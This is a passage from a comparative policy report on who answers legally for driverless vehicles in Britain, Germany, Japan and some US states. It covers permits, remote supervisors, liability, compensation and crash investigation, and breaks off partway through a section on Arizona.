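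Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants them for taxi-like services in England and bus-like services throughout Great Britain. It needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority for taxi-like services, and from any public body that controls the bus network for bus-like services. In London, Transport for London (TfL) makes both decisions.

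TfL can agree to a robotaxi service or refuse it, but cannot manage it. According to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*, London's mayor wants TfL to have more control and wants a cap on the number of robotaxis. A local authority that cannot limit a service once it is running has some reason to be slow to agree to it.

### The pilot rules

Until the rest of the Act takes effect, a company that wants to run cars with no safety driver has to use a temporary scheme. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) explains that a taxi-like pilot needs three approvals:

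- **A vehicle special order** exempts the car from rules it cannot obey, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended.
- **A listing under the 2018 Act** recognises that the car can drive itself safely, and makes its insurer automatically liable when it does.
- **A passenger permit** covers the service.

The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must not need anyone to monitor it. Remote assistants may only give advice. Inspectors visit the operator to check whether it can detect and respond to problems. Cars without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the present rules, so the first driverless taxis will probably have a steering wheel and an empty driver's seat.

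The company must report a collision within 24 hours of learning about it and keep records of safety incidents for at least three years. Victims should be able to see these records as far as data protection law allows, but the Act does not guarantee them access.

The permit holder remains responsible when it hires contractors. A single person must sign the information the company gives to the DVSA. The Department for Transport says this person should have access to the information and the "skills, resources and authority" to do the job. The Act does not guarantee any of these to an ASDE's nominated individual.

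The pilot rules are weaker on traffic offences. If an empty car runs a red light, the company must report it, and the government can revoke the special order or take action against the permit. But the guidance does not identify anyone whom the police could charge as the driver, and no ASDE exists yet to answer for the infraction. The permit scheme does have its own rules. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, for example, a permit holder commits an infringement if it misleads passengers into thinking that its permit covers a service that is not covered.

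### The London robotaxis

Uber and the British company Wayve started offering rides in London on 3 September 2026 without using the pilot scheme. TfL had licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles in August. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. Passengers who book an ordinary Uber may get one of these cars at no extra cost, but can ask for a conventional ride instead.

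*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a private hire licence requires a licensed driver to sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remain legally responsible throughout the journey. No company in London had finished even the first stage of the permit process by early September. The DVSA was still inviting applications in late November.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had hoped to open a full service in London by September 2026. In November, Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reported that driverless operation in London still lacked DVSA approval and operating guidelines from TfL, and that Waymo would probably not launch before 2027. Waymo's cars have been mapping the streets with safety drivers aboard. Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American company Lyft, is testing about 24 cars from the Chinese company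 Baidu in Brent and hopes to go driverless in 2027.

The reported incidents in London have been minor. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, relaying a report by Autocar magazine, describes a Wayve car that stopped behind a parked vehicle in Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around it. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that a Waymo car woke residents of a London street at 4 a.m. after taking a dead-end route three times in a week.

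Waymo's problems in the United States may affect its British plans. California barred the company's cars from motorways in November 2026 after several of them drove into a construction zone. Britain's transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, met Waymo that month to discuss the London trials.

### Who answers in the meantime

If a Wayve car with a passenger aboard runs a red light today, its safety driver is legally responsible. He does not have the immunity that the Act will give a user-in-charge, because his job is to watch the road and correct the car. Legally, he is in much the same position as a driver using Level 2 assistance. Holding him responsible is reasonable when he can see the mistake coming and brake, but less so when the software makes the car swerve without warning.

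The safety driver may also make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the 2018 Act covers a vehicle only when it is in a mode where no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A supervised robotaxi needs monitoring, so the insurer does not appear to be automatically liable, although the firm thinks this could depend on the car's operating mode.

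A cyclist hit by a car in a supervised trial would then probably have to show that the safety driver or somebody else was negligent. If a driverless car in the pilot scheme hit her, she could claim from its insurer without proving fault. The government could remove this difference by extending the insurer's automatic liability to supervised trials. The companies already have to insure the cars, and the cyclist cannot tell whether the driver or the software made the mistake.

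### What the trials can teach

The London rides will provide evidence about Wayve's software and its safety drivers, but very little about the no-user-in-charge operator. In Whitehall, the person in the car noticed the problem and could drive around it. Without him, the operator would have had to detect that the car was stuck, and an assistant would have had to work out why and advise the car while traffic built up behind it. Even a year of rides without a serious accident would not show that a control room can do this for a hundred cars.

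Pilots without safety drivers would be a much better test, and the Department for Transport plans to collect data on safety and remote assistance from any that go ahead. The most useful figures would be how often cars need help, how long they wait for it and how many cars each assistant handles.

The pilot results may come too late to shape the rules. If the first driverless service opened in mid-2027 on a 12-month permit, it would still be running when the rest of the Act is due to take effect. The government could delay the permanent scheme, or it could license operators before it had a full year's experience of any driverless taxi service in Britain, starting with short licences and limits on fleet size. Short licences look better, because they would let ministers tighten the rules later without leaving driverless services indefinitely under a pilot scheme that has no ASDE.

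## What must Germany's technical supervisor do, and has the role been tested?

Germany's technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) is a person who can switch off a driverless vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not drive the vehicle or have to watch it constantly. German law has provided for the role since 2021, but in April 2026 no vehicle in the country had the permit needed to run with only a remote supervisor.

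Parliament created the role by adding sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The government set the details, including the supervisor's qualifications, in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Germany and France were the first European countries to legislate for Level 4. In 2021 neither the EU nor the UN had rules on using such vehicles, and Germany intended its own to apply until EU-wide rules arrived.

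### Three approvals

A driverless vehicle needs three approvals before it can carry anyone in regular service. The manufacturer first obtains an operating permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal vehicle authority, or an equivalent EU approval. The vehicle's keeper, such as a bus company, then chooses the streets where the vehicle will run and asks the responsible authority, usually a state one, to approve them as its operating area. Finally, the keeper registers the vehicle.

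Officials learn who the supervisor is at the second stage, before the vehicle carries passengers, because the keeper must submit the supervisor's criminal record certificate and driving records with the application. The keeper must also report any change of supervisor immediately. A pedestrian hit by the vehicle would find it harder to learn the supervisor's name, because these rules do not put it on a public register, whereas Britain publicly registers the name of the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE).

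### A blocked street

Suppose a driverless minibus with six passengers comes up behind a removal van blocking its lane. It can get past only by crossing a solid white line.

1. **The bus stops.** It could continue only by breaking traffic law, so it must put itself into what the Act calls a minimal-risk condition. It stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights.
2. **The supervisor speaks to the passengers.** She must contact them immediately and take any steps that road safety requires.
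3. **The bus proposes a manoeuvre**, such as crossing the line once the opposite lane is clear, and sends her data to help her judge it.
4. **The supervisor investigates.** Before she ends the stop, she must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result.
5. **She decides.** She must approve the manoeuvre if the data let her assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
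6. **The bus checks and drives.** It must refuse a manoeuvre that she has specified if it would endanger anyone, and return to the minimal-risk condition. Otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If the stopped bus is a hazard, the keeper's staff must get it off the road at once, and the supervisor afterwards uses the stored data to investigate. The bus must also stop safely if it loses its radio link, reaches the edge of its operating area or develops a serious fault. The supervisor or a passenger can deactivate it at any time.

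A breakdown is much harder to handle from a control room. If a defect caused the stop, the ordinance requires somebody to drive the vehicle manually until the defect is fixed. That person can use a remote control from outside the vehicle, but only at walking pace and within six metres. An operator therefore needs people who can reach a broken vehicle quickly.

The sixth step partly settles how far a car may rely on advice from a remote assistant, a question Britain's Department for Transport left open. In Germany the vehicle must check for itself whether a manoeuvre would endanger people. But the check works only if the vehicle recognises the danger, and the supervisor may be looking at the scene because the vehicle could not interpret it.

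Most of the technical supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. She must deactivate the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and she must respond when it reports a fault. If a bus misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow and keeps going, it sends no signal, and she has probably breached no duty. German law involves the supervisor only in exceptional cases, which avoids Matthias's objection to having an expert for every machine but also means that she cannot be held accountable for errors the vehicle does not detect.

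### Keeper, supervisor and manufacturer

Most of the work falls to the keeper and the manufacturer.

| Party | Main duties | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Maintain and inspect the vehicle, appoint and equip the supervisor, store data | Paying victims without being at fault, losing approval for the operating area |
| Supervisor | Assess manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, respond to faults, contact passengers after a stop | Paying damages if a claimant proves fault |
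| Manufacturer | Assess risks, protect the vehicle against hacking, declare that it meets the Act's requirements, train staff | Losing the operating permit, product liability claims |

The keeper must ensure that staff test-drive the vehicle every day before service and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every 90 days. The people in charge of this work must be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with at least three years' experience in the motor trade, and must have completed the manufacturer's training.

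The keeper must also ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. A keeper who is a suitably qualified individual can do them personally. Otherwise, the keeper must appoint a supervisor and provide a suitable control room and computer systems. At least on paper, this puts the supervisor in a better position than shipping's designated person ashore, because the law requires the keeper to provide the equipment.

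Germany has no exact equivalent of Britain's ASDE. The manufacturer comes closest, because it must make a binding declaration that the vehicle can do everything the Act requires. The KBA can demand access to the software and algorithms, and must withdraw the operating permit if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. An appeal does not suspend the withdrawal.

### Who pays after a crash

If the minibus crosses the white line with the supervisor's approval and injures a cyclist, the keeper is liable whether or not anyone was careless. The only general defence is force majeure, which, as the research service explains, does not normally cover a technical defect or software error. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For accidents caused by automated driving functions, parliament doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for personal injury to 10 million euros.

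The driver of an ordinary German car is also liable, unless he proves that he took proper care. The technical supervisor does not face this presumption of fault, so the cyclist would have to prove under general tort law that the supervisor intentionally or negligently breached one of her duties, for example by approving the manoeuvre without looking at the images.

The difference seems fair because a driver sees the road and controls the car continuously, whereas the supervisor depends on what the vehicle sends her and becomes involved only after it has stopped. The cyclist loses little, since the keeper's insurer pays either way. Proving fault would matter more if a full bus crashed and the injuries cost more than 10 million euros. To recover the excess, the passengers would need a claim outside the keeper's capped liability, such as one against a careless supervisor or the maker of a defective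 vehicle.

German law requires the keeper to store data when the supervisor intervenes and when there is an accident or near miss. The data include the times at which the supervisor approved manoeuvres and the commands that the vehicle received from outside. Under the statute, anyone who needs these data to pursue or defend a claim after an accident can demand them from the keeper, but the ordinance allows only public authorities to collect and use them. A statute should prevail over an ordinance, but the research service still lists unclear access for insurers as a possible cause of delay.

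Insurers have more trouble than victims. After paying a claim, they often fail to recover the money from the manufacturer because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the system's data. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, should make recovery somewhat easier. It treats software as a product and relaxes the burden of proof for injured people where a system is very complex.

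#### No fine for a careless supervisor

The ordinance allows fines for breaches such as running a vehicle without a permit or withholding documents from the authorities, but not for neglecting the supervisor's duties. A supervisor could approve a manoeuvre without investigating why the vehicle had stopped and, if nobody got hurt, the ordinance would not penalise her. If somebody died, she could presumably still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law.

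The authority's strongest sanction applies to the keeper. If the supervisor no longer meets the legal requirements, the authority must withdraw its approval of the operating area, and the vehicles have to stop running. This gives the keeper a powerful reason to appoint someone competent, but closing a bus service is too severe a response to a single lapse, such as a skipped form. A modest fine for the keeper when its control room breaks the rules would fill this gap better than a fine for the supervisor, who may have skipped the form because she had too many vehicles to look after.

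### Does the supervisor need to be an engineer?

The supervisor must have a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or be a state-certified technician in one of those fields. The supervisor must also have completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a driving licence for its class, such as a bus licence for a full-size bus. The supervisor must be reliable, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points.

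A 2024 study by Fraunhofer IAO, a German research institute, reported that companies considered the requirements too high both for supervisors and for the staff who carry out the daily checks. The car parts maker Continental asked the government to simplify the monitoring duties, arguing that large-scale tests and regular service would otherwise be unthinkable. The research service, which summarises these views, warns that studies in this field often repeat what the industry has told researchers.

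The supervisor can delegate work to helpers if the vehicle's keeper consents, which weakens the complaint. Helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but they don't need a degree. They must complete training from the manufacturer at least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated breakdowns. A helper with the right driving licence can approve manoeuvres. A transport company could therefore staff most of its screens with former bus drivers and name an engineer as the supervisor.

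That would also be a sensible division of work. An engineering degree helps someone work out why a vehicle has stopped and whether it is safe to start again, but it is much less useful for judging whether a bus can get past a removal van, which an experienced bus driver has done hundreds of times. The government could reasonably let such a driver be the named supervisor on a simple route, provided an engineer was on call for technical faults.

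Delegation makes it less clear who answers for a mistake. If a helper approves a bad manoeuvre while the engineer is dealing with another vehicle, she would probably be at fault only if she had chosen or instructed him badly. The ordinance requires her to record that he passed his training, so she would have at least some evidence. But she may end up formally responsible while other people make nearly all the decisions. Baum and colleagues warned about this kind of formal assignment without real control.

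### The remote driver

A separate regulation of July 2025, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung, allows remote driving, which the technical supervisor never does from her control room.

In the removal van example, the supervisor would approve a path and the bus would drive it. A remote driver would steer and brake the bus himself, so he would need to watch the road constantly and could drive only one vehicle at a time. A delay in the video could cause him to hit something, whereas the supervisor can wait for a better picture because the bus is standing still.

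It would make sense for the law to treat him as a driver and presume that he is at fault, which it does not do for the supervisor, because he has much more control over each movement of the vehicle. The keeper would still owe the victim compensation, so an injured pedestrian would not have to prove the driver's negligence to be compensated, as she might in Britain.

### What has actually happened

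On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. About 15 projects were testing driverless buses and shuttles in German cities, but no company had moved a Level 4 pilot into regular service.

These tests reveal little about remote supervision, because the Act requires a technical supervisor to be physically present and constantly monitor any vehicle used to test a Level 4 function. The KBA can exempt test vehicles from many rules, but the ordinance's list of possible exemptions does not include this one. A company can set up a control room and practise with it, but someone at the vehicle must still be able to step in when the control room is slow or wrong.

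The best-known trial is in Hamburg, where Moia, a subsidiary of Volkswagen, began carrying members of the public in self-driving electric minibuses in July 2026. ecomento's *Moia startet in Hamburg Testbetrieb mit Fahrgästen* (2026) reports that selected residents who had registered in advance could book free shared rides in parts of three districts, and that Moia planned to use up to ten vehicles. Every ride had a safety driver aboard. Hochbahn, the city's public transport company, is due to follow with vehicles from another manufacturer.

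The project is behind schedule. Moia originally planned to carry passengers from mid-2025, according to MOPO's *Ab heute rollen selbstfahrende Moias durch Hamburg*. In 2023 the city's transport authority announced that up to 10,000 autonomous vehicles would be on Hamburg's streets by 2030, but the figure now being discussed is a few hundred. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* reports that the trial should already have ended.

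Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz both aimed to launch Level 4 robotaxis for business customers in Germany during 2026. A permit for either would allow a supervisor to work without a colleague in the vehicle. The state authority could still ban passengers for an initial period.

### Why nobody was using the law

The approval process is one likely cause. A company that wants to run the same vehicle in Hamburg and Munich must get an operating area approved by each state's authority, and firms told Fraunhofer IAO they feared that procedures would differ between states. The transport ministry published common assessment criteria in 2024, but only as recommendations. The KBA, which issues the vehicle's permit, must also approve later changes to the vehicle. Germany's association of transport companies objects that an update to improve passenger comfort should not trigger a new assessment of the whole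 system.

Companies also complain about the EU's small-series limit. Under the rules the research service described in May 2026, manufacturers could use EU approval for Level 4 vehicles only in series of up to 1,500 a year. The limit makes development costs harder to recover, which may put off investors. It cannot directly explain why Germany had no permitted vehicles, since nobody had come near 1,500.

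Cost and weak demand probably matter more. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany for about 6,000 euros extra, and announced in early 2026 that they would drop them. Press reports blamed high costs and low demand. The supervisor rules don't explain the decision, because a Level 3 car has a driver and needs no technical supervisor. Robotaxis are a different business, and one study that the research service cites suggested that they might be profitable even if they operated only in Germany. But a robotaxi company saves a driver's wages only if its vehicles can run without a safety driver, and the Hamburg vehicles still carried one in July 2026.

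The supervisor requirement adds to costs, especially for small fleets. The keeper must show that someone can deactivate the vehicles and approve manoeuvres at all times in the operating area. Staffing one desk day and night takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. With ten minibuses, that is one employee for every two vehicles. With a few hundred, the cost per vehicle could be small, depending on how many vehicles one person can supervise. The ordinance's section on the supervisor sets no maximum number of vehicles per person.

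The required qualifications probably make recruitment slower and more expensive, but they do not seem to be the main obstacle. Helpers can do much of the work, and the association of transport companies thinks existing law already makes regular driverless service possible in principle. Industry bodies and companies most consistently asked for common international rules, so that they could sell the same vehicle abroad. Relaxing the degree requirement would help a small operator with its wage bill, but it would not help a vehicle meet the technical standard.

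The government could still make it easier to find out whether the role works. The Act lets the transport ministry issue ordinances that create exceptions for testing, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The ministry could use this to let a few vehicles with a good test record run slowly on a fixed route, with no trained person aboard and a supervisor in a control room. This would give it some evidence of how quickly the supervisor responds before companies ask to run hundreds of vehicles this way.

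## How has Japan's supervisor of driverless vehicles worked in service?

Japan has had supervisors for driverless vehicles in public service since May 2023, so the role has a longer record there than in Germany, but that record is still limited. By May 2026 the authorities had granted 12 permits, and on at least one of the routes the supervisor rode in the vehicle. A vehicle on the first service hit a parked bicycle within six months, without injuring its passengers. Officials have only outlined when a supervisor would be to blame for a more serious accident.

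### Getting a permit

Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022 to allow Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver from 1 April 2023. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa Partners, explains that the Act calls this "specified automated operation" and excludes it from the definition of driving.

A company that wants to run such a service applies to the public safety commission of the prefecture, the body that oversees the local police. It submits an operating plan covering the vehicles, the route, the dates, the people involved and how they will monitor the vehicles. It needs permission again if it changes the plan. The commission applies five tests:

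1. The vehicle is capable of specified automated operation.
2. It will run only within its approved conditions, such as place, time and weather.
3. The company and its staff can be expected to carry out their legal duties smoothly and reliably.
4. The service is unlikely to disrupt other traffic seriously.
5. It carries people or goods, and benefits local residents.

The commission consults the transport ministry about the first two tests and the local mayor about the fifth, according to 成富's (2025) presentation for the National Police Agency, *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について*. Under the fifth test, a commission could refuse a safe service that did not benefit the town, and it is hard to see how a private owner could get a permit for her own car to drive her to work.

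### What the supervisor does

The permit holder must keep to the plan, train its staff and display a sign on the vehicle while it drives itself. It must also appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. The team also includes someone the supervisor can send to the scene of an accident.

The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because legally she is not driving. According to The Legal 500's *Rulemaking developments for Level 4 autonomous driving*, draft rules of late 2022 required only that she could see and hear, could use the monitoring equipment and was not otherwise unfit for the job. The permit holder must also train her. These requirements are much lighter than the engineering qualification Germany requires of its technical supervisor. She still has to know the traffic rules, since she may have to prevent a vehicle from being parked illegally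 after its run.

The draft rules were stricter about the supervisor's equipment. They required it to give her the vehicle's location, clear live video and sound from inside and around the vehicle, and a way to talk to people in and near it. The system also had to record all of this and alert her at once if a connection failed.

The supervisor must respond when the vehicle meets something it cannot handle, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It is less clear how closely she must watch the rest of the time. The first duty on 成富's list is to check that the remote monitoring equipment is working, which is different from watching the road. Yet in the Digital Agency's record of a May 2026 government meeting, *Mobility Working Group (16th)* (2026), a communications ministry official described continuous remote monitoring as mandatory. A supervisor could check that every screen was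 working and still miss what was on one of them. Whether that would breach her duty matters a great deal if she oversees several vehicles.

After an accident, the supervisor must notify the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, send the third team member to the scene and report to the police. Unlike an ordinary driver, a remote supervisor isn't there to help the injured, so how soon the company can help them may depend on how far away it stations its staff. The permit could reasonably set a maximum arrival time.

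### The first service and its accident

The first service opened in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, on a two-kilometre stretch of disused railway. It needed three approvals. The transport ministry (MLIT) approved the vehicle on 30 March 2023 and registered the passenger service on 2 May, according to its announcement *国内初！運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023). The prefecture's public safety commission granted the permit on 11 May. Machizukuri ZEN Connect, a company the town had entrusted with the service, began carrying passengers on 21 May, according to the economy ministry's *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (METI, 2023).

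The service ran in about the easiest conditions possible on a public route. METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023) describes seven-seat electric carts that followed a magnetic wire in the ground at no more than 12 kilometres an hour. Three ran at a time, with a fourth in reserve. They could not operate when night, fog, snow or heavy rain would prevent them from detecting pedestrians, or when the road was icy.

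In October 2023 one of the carts hit a bicycle parked at the roadside. None of the four passengers was hurt, according to AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended*, and the service stopped running.

The Level 4 version hit a bicycle, which the system was built to avoid. Bicycles were foreseeable on this route because the carts ran on a path reserved for pedestrians and cyclists. When the transport ministry (MLIT) approved an earlier Level 3 version in 2021, its *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可* described the equipment as able to detect and respond to pedestrians, bicycles and other obstacles.

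A remote supervisor would have had little chance of preventing a collision like this. In the Level 3 stage, one remote operator ran three carts. At 12 kilometres an hour, an operator who looked at the wrong screen for three seconds would miss ten metres of a cart's travel. As in Germany, a vehicle that has not recognised an obstacle also sends the supervisor no request for help. The speed limit probably did more to protect the passengers than any supervisor could have.

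The accident supports a modest case for the role. Someone in a control room can call for help, send a colleague and report to the police, which would be hard for a vehicle to do on its own. But because the passengers were unhurt, the accident shows little about how well a supervisor would handle an emergency, and even less about whom the courts would blame for a death.

### Twelve permits

In early 2025 the National Public Safety Commission's *警察における取組について* counted seven permits. The Digital Agency's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's plan for mobility services, gives a cumulative total of 12 by May 2026. The permits range from Kamishihoro in the north to Matsuyama in the south-west, and include places in Tokyo and Osaka. The number of services running at any one time is probably lower, because Shiojiri, a city in Nagano Prefecture, appears twice, and the Osaka permit may have been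 for the shuttle buses at the 2025 World Expo, which has closed.

Some of these services carry passengers regularly. Jiji Press' *Aichi Eyes Japan’s First Level 4 Expressway Autonomous Bus Service* (2026) reported that Level 4 vehicles had started operating in Shiojiri and the town of Taki. In Kashiwa, near Tokyo, a service that uses information from traffic signals began in January 2026. But most of the activity is still trials. Tests of automated buses, trucks or cars took place in more than 60 places in the 2025 financial year, and the Digital Agency acknowledges that many were brief or covered only a small area.

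The government wants 10,000 automated service vehicles by the 2030 financial year. A transport ministry official told the May 2026 meeting that this was about a thousand times the current number. The official described it as a major goal and said the ministry had not calculated it from forecasts for each kind of vehicle.

#### Supervisors on board

Japanese law lets the supervisor ride in the vehicle, which makes a service easier to start but provides less evidence about remote supervision. In Hitachi, a supervisor was aboard the buses that made the country's longest Level 4 commercial run, on a dedicated busway. The operators were still developing and testing a remotely monitored version in the 2025 financial year.

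An on-board supervisor can see a passenger fall and speak to a cyclist through the window. Employing one costs about as much as employing a driver, though the company can recruit people without a bus licence. The government is interested in driverless vehicles mainly because of a shortage of drivers, so it wants one remote supervisor to watch several vehicles and eventually dozens. The economy ministry's plans from 2026 include finding ways to make remotely supervised services easier to run. More than three years after Eiheiji opened, Japan's experience shows that a company can fill the post, but provides much less evidence that one person can supervise a large fleet.

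#### Why services start late

A driverless service can be delayed even after its vehicle is approved, as happened on the Kesennuma line in north-eastern Japan, where the railway company JR East runs large buses, partly on bus-only roads. The transport ministry approved a Level 4 bus with a top speed of 60 kilometres an hour in March 2024, and driverless operation was due to start that autumn. In October JR East postponed it. City-Yuwa Partners' *2025 Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the delay to slow testing, construction and procedures, but says the detailed reasons are uncertain.

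The Digital Agency's list of permits includes one for Tome and Minamisanriku, apparently for this line. It is listed after Kashiwa's permit, which dates from December 2025. If the list is chronological, JR East received its permit more than a year later than planned.

Approvals used to take about 11 months, which was a large part of the problem. In 2024 the government set out to cut this to two months by publishing clearer criteria, sharing past cases and putting the process online. There were also practical obstacles that faster approval would not remove. In interviews covering 13 areas the government had chosen for early commercial services, officials found that staff in many areas still had to take over at station forecourts, when turning right across traffic, and around parked cars and bicycles. Some routes also had patches of weak mobile signal, which makes remote supervision unreliable.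 In many areas an automated service still cost more than one with a driver.

These obstacles have little to do with the supervisor's qualifications. Japan requires neither a degree nor a driving licence, yet it had only 12 permits after three years. This suggests that Germany's engineering requirement is not the main obstacle there either.

### Who is driving?

One criticism in Japanese legal scholarship is that parliament renamed driving without settling who does it. A bus carrying passengers through traffic is being driven in the ordinary sense, whether or not the statute uses the word. On this view, the law should first identify the driver. Japanese lawmakers have instead debated which services to allow, such as truck convoys or privately owned cars.

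Japan's parliament could assign the driver's former duties, such as calling an ambulance, one by one to the supervisor or the permit holder without needing a theory of driving. This approach works well for reporting accidents.

Problems arise with drivers' duties that are hard to transfer to someone else. The Road Traffic Act requires a driver to steer and brake in a way that endangers nobody. If a driverless bus passes too close to a cyclist, the supervisor did not steer it, and the permit holder may have followed its plan exactly. The rule still sets a standard for how the bus should drive, but nobody in the bus or the control room has obviously broken it. The critics are right that an offence written for drivers fits this case badly. Treating the supervisor as the driver would be worse, because she would be responsible for steering she could not control.

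The police are trying to clarify the standard for automated vehicles. In 2025 they asked developers which traffic rules were hard to apply to these vehicles, and gave their answers at a meeting. The National Police Agency's *自動運転における道路交通法の解釈に関する警察の取組* (2026) cites a United Nations document of June 2024, under which an automated system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard helps engineers design the bus, but it does not identify who should be punished when the bus does not meet it.

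#### Penalties and serious negligence

The permit holder bears the most direct regulatory risk, since the authorities can take administrative action against it if it breaks the law. By comparison, the driver of a Level 3 car who deliberately uses the system outside its permitted conditions risks up to three months in prison.

At the May 2026 meeting, Yumi Kawabata, a motoring journalist on the working group, asked who would be at fault if a supervisor was remotely in charge of 10 or 20 vehicles and one had a serious accident. A Cabinet Secretariat official replied that, in principle, the system and the vehicle are responsible for the driving. An inquiry would first examine whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, then whether it met the safety standards, and also whether the supervisor had done what the role required. His understanding was that the supervisor would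 be held responsible if she had been seriously negligent.

This order of questions makes sense because it starts with the machine that made the decision. The high threshold should also protect a supervisor who glances at the wrong screen, but presumably not one who falls asleep or ignores an alarm.

Kawabata's question is still hard to answer for the cases in between. Suppose a supervisor has 20 vehicles, three of them stop at once, and a fourth hits a pedestrian while she is talking to passengers in the first. She has hardly been negligent, but the company that gave her 20 vehicles may have been. A public safety commission can attach conditions to a permit, and the operating plan already has to describe the monitoring. The simplest remedy would be to limit the number of vehicles per supervisor in each permit. A company that exceeded the limit would plainly be at fault, and a supervisor given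 too many vehicles would have a good defence.

The supervisor also needs to know what she may tell a vehicle to do. In the 2025 financial year, the police studied vehicles that get stuck on public roads and set out an approach to remote assistance. German law already specifies how a supervisor approves a manoeuvre. Japan's rules will have to be equally specific before anyone can fairly decide whether a supervisor's advice was negligent.

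### Compensation and accident investigation

Victims do not have to wait for an answer about the supervisor before they are compensated. The Cabinet Secretariat official explained that compensation would come under the existing liability of whoever operates the vehicle, such as the bus company for a bus or the owner for a private car. He also said that vehicles too old to receive new software would no longer meet the safety standards and would fail their inspection. This would take them off the road, but their owners would lose the use of them.

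Another member, Yosuke Hidaka, raised harder cases. The fault might lie with a foreign manufacturer from which it is difficult to recover money, or with a communications failure for which nobody in Japan is responsible. He suggested that the state might have to pay some of the compensation. State payment seems unnecessary for the victim of a bus accident as long as the bus company is liable and insured. The problem is mainly for the company and its insurer, which may be unable to recover what they pay.

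Crash investigation may be the weakest part of the system. Japan already has a committee for accidents involving automated vehicles, and 自動運転車事故調査委員会's *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023) covers a collision involving a bus in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. The committee, which aimed to prevent similar accidents and not to assign blame, published the report in September 2023, two years after the Games. If it took that long to identify a software fault, hundreds of similar vehicles could be on the road by then.

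In May 2025 a transport ministry working group published interim proposals for giving the work to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the country's accident investigation agency. A year later, a ministry official said the new system would be set up between autumn 2026 and the following year. But according to the Digital Agency's July 2026 plan, the ministry was still considering the arrangements, including any legislation.

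Vehicles at Level 3 and above must carry a device that records how the automated system was operating. The investigators will need this data quickly, because owners currently have to keep it for only six months. The manufacturer may encrypt the records, although the police can require it to make them readable. In newer systems that use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to controlling the vehicle, even complete records may not show why the model made a particular decision.

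The supervisor's own recordings could also be valuable evidence, and they could help convict her. If the government legislates for the new system, it should also settle whether prosecutors can use what she tells the investigators, as Britain's Act does for answers to formal demands.

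## Who answers for driverless cars in American states, where most of them run?

American states have mostly made a company answer for a driverless car without creating a new legal role. Arizona and Texas treat the driving system as the driver and send any traffic ticket to a person or company responsible for it. California regulates manufacturers through permits. Unlike Germany, none of the three states requires the company to name an individual to supervise its cars.

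These laws cover far more driving than the schemes in Britain, Germany and Japan. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles.

### Arizona and Texas

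The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* treats the driving system as the driver for the purpose of deciding whether the car broke a traffic law. Because software can't pay a fine, the statute also requires a person to file a written statement before the car runs without a human driver. The statement acknowledges that the car can obey traffic laws and stop safely if its system fails, and that the person filing it may be ticketed for the car's violations.

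This is close to a designated accountable person, because somebody agrees in advance to accept the tickets. But the section does not require that person to control the software. A taxi company could apparently file the statement for cars programmed by another company, then pay for mistakes it could not correct. The Arizona Legislature's 2026 bill *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* would instead treat the manufacturer or operator listed in a state registry as the driver.

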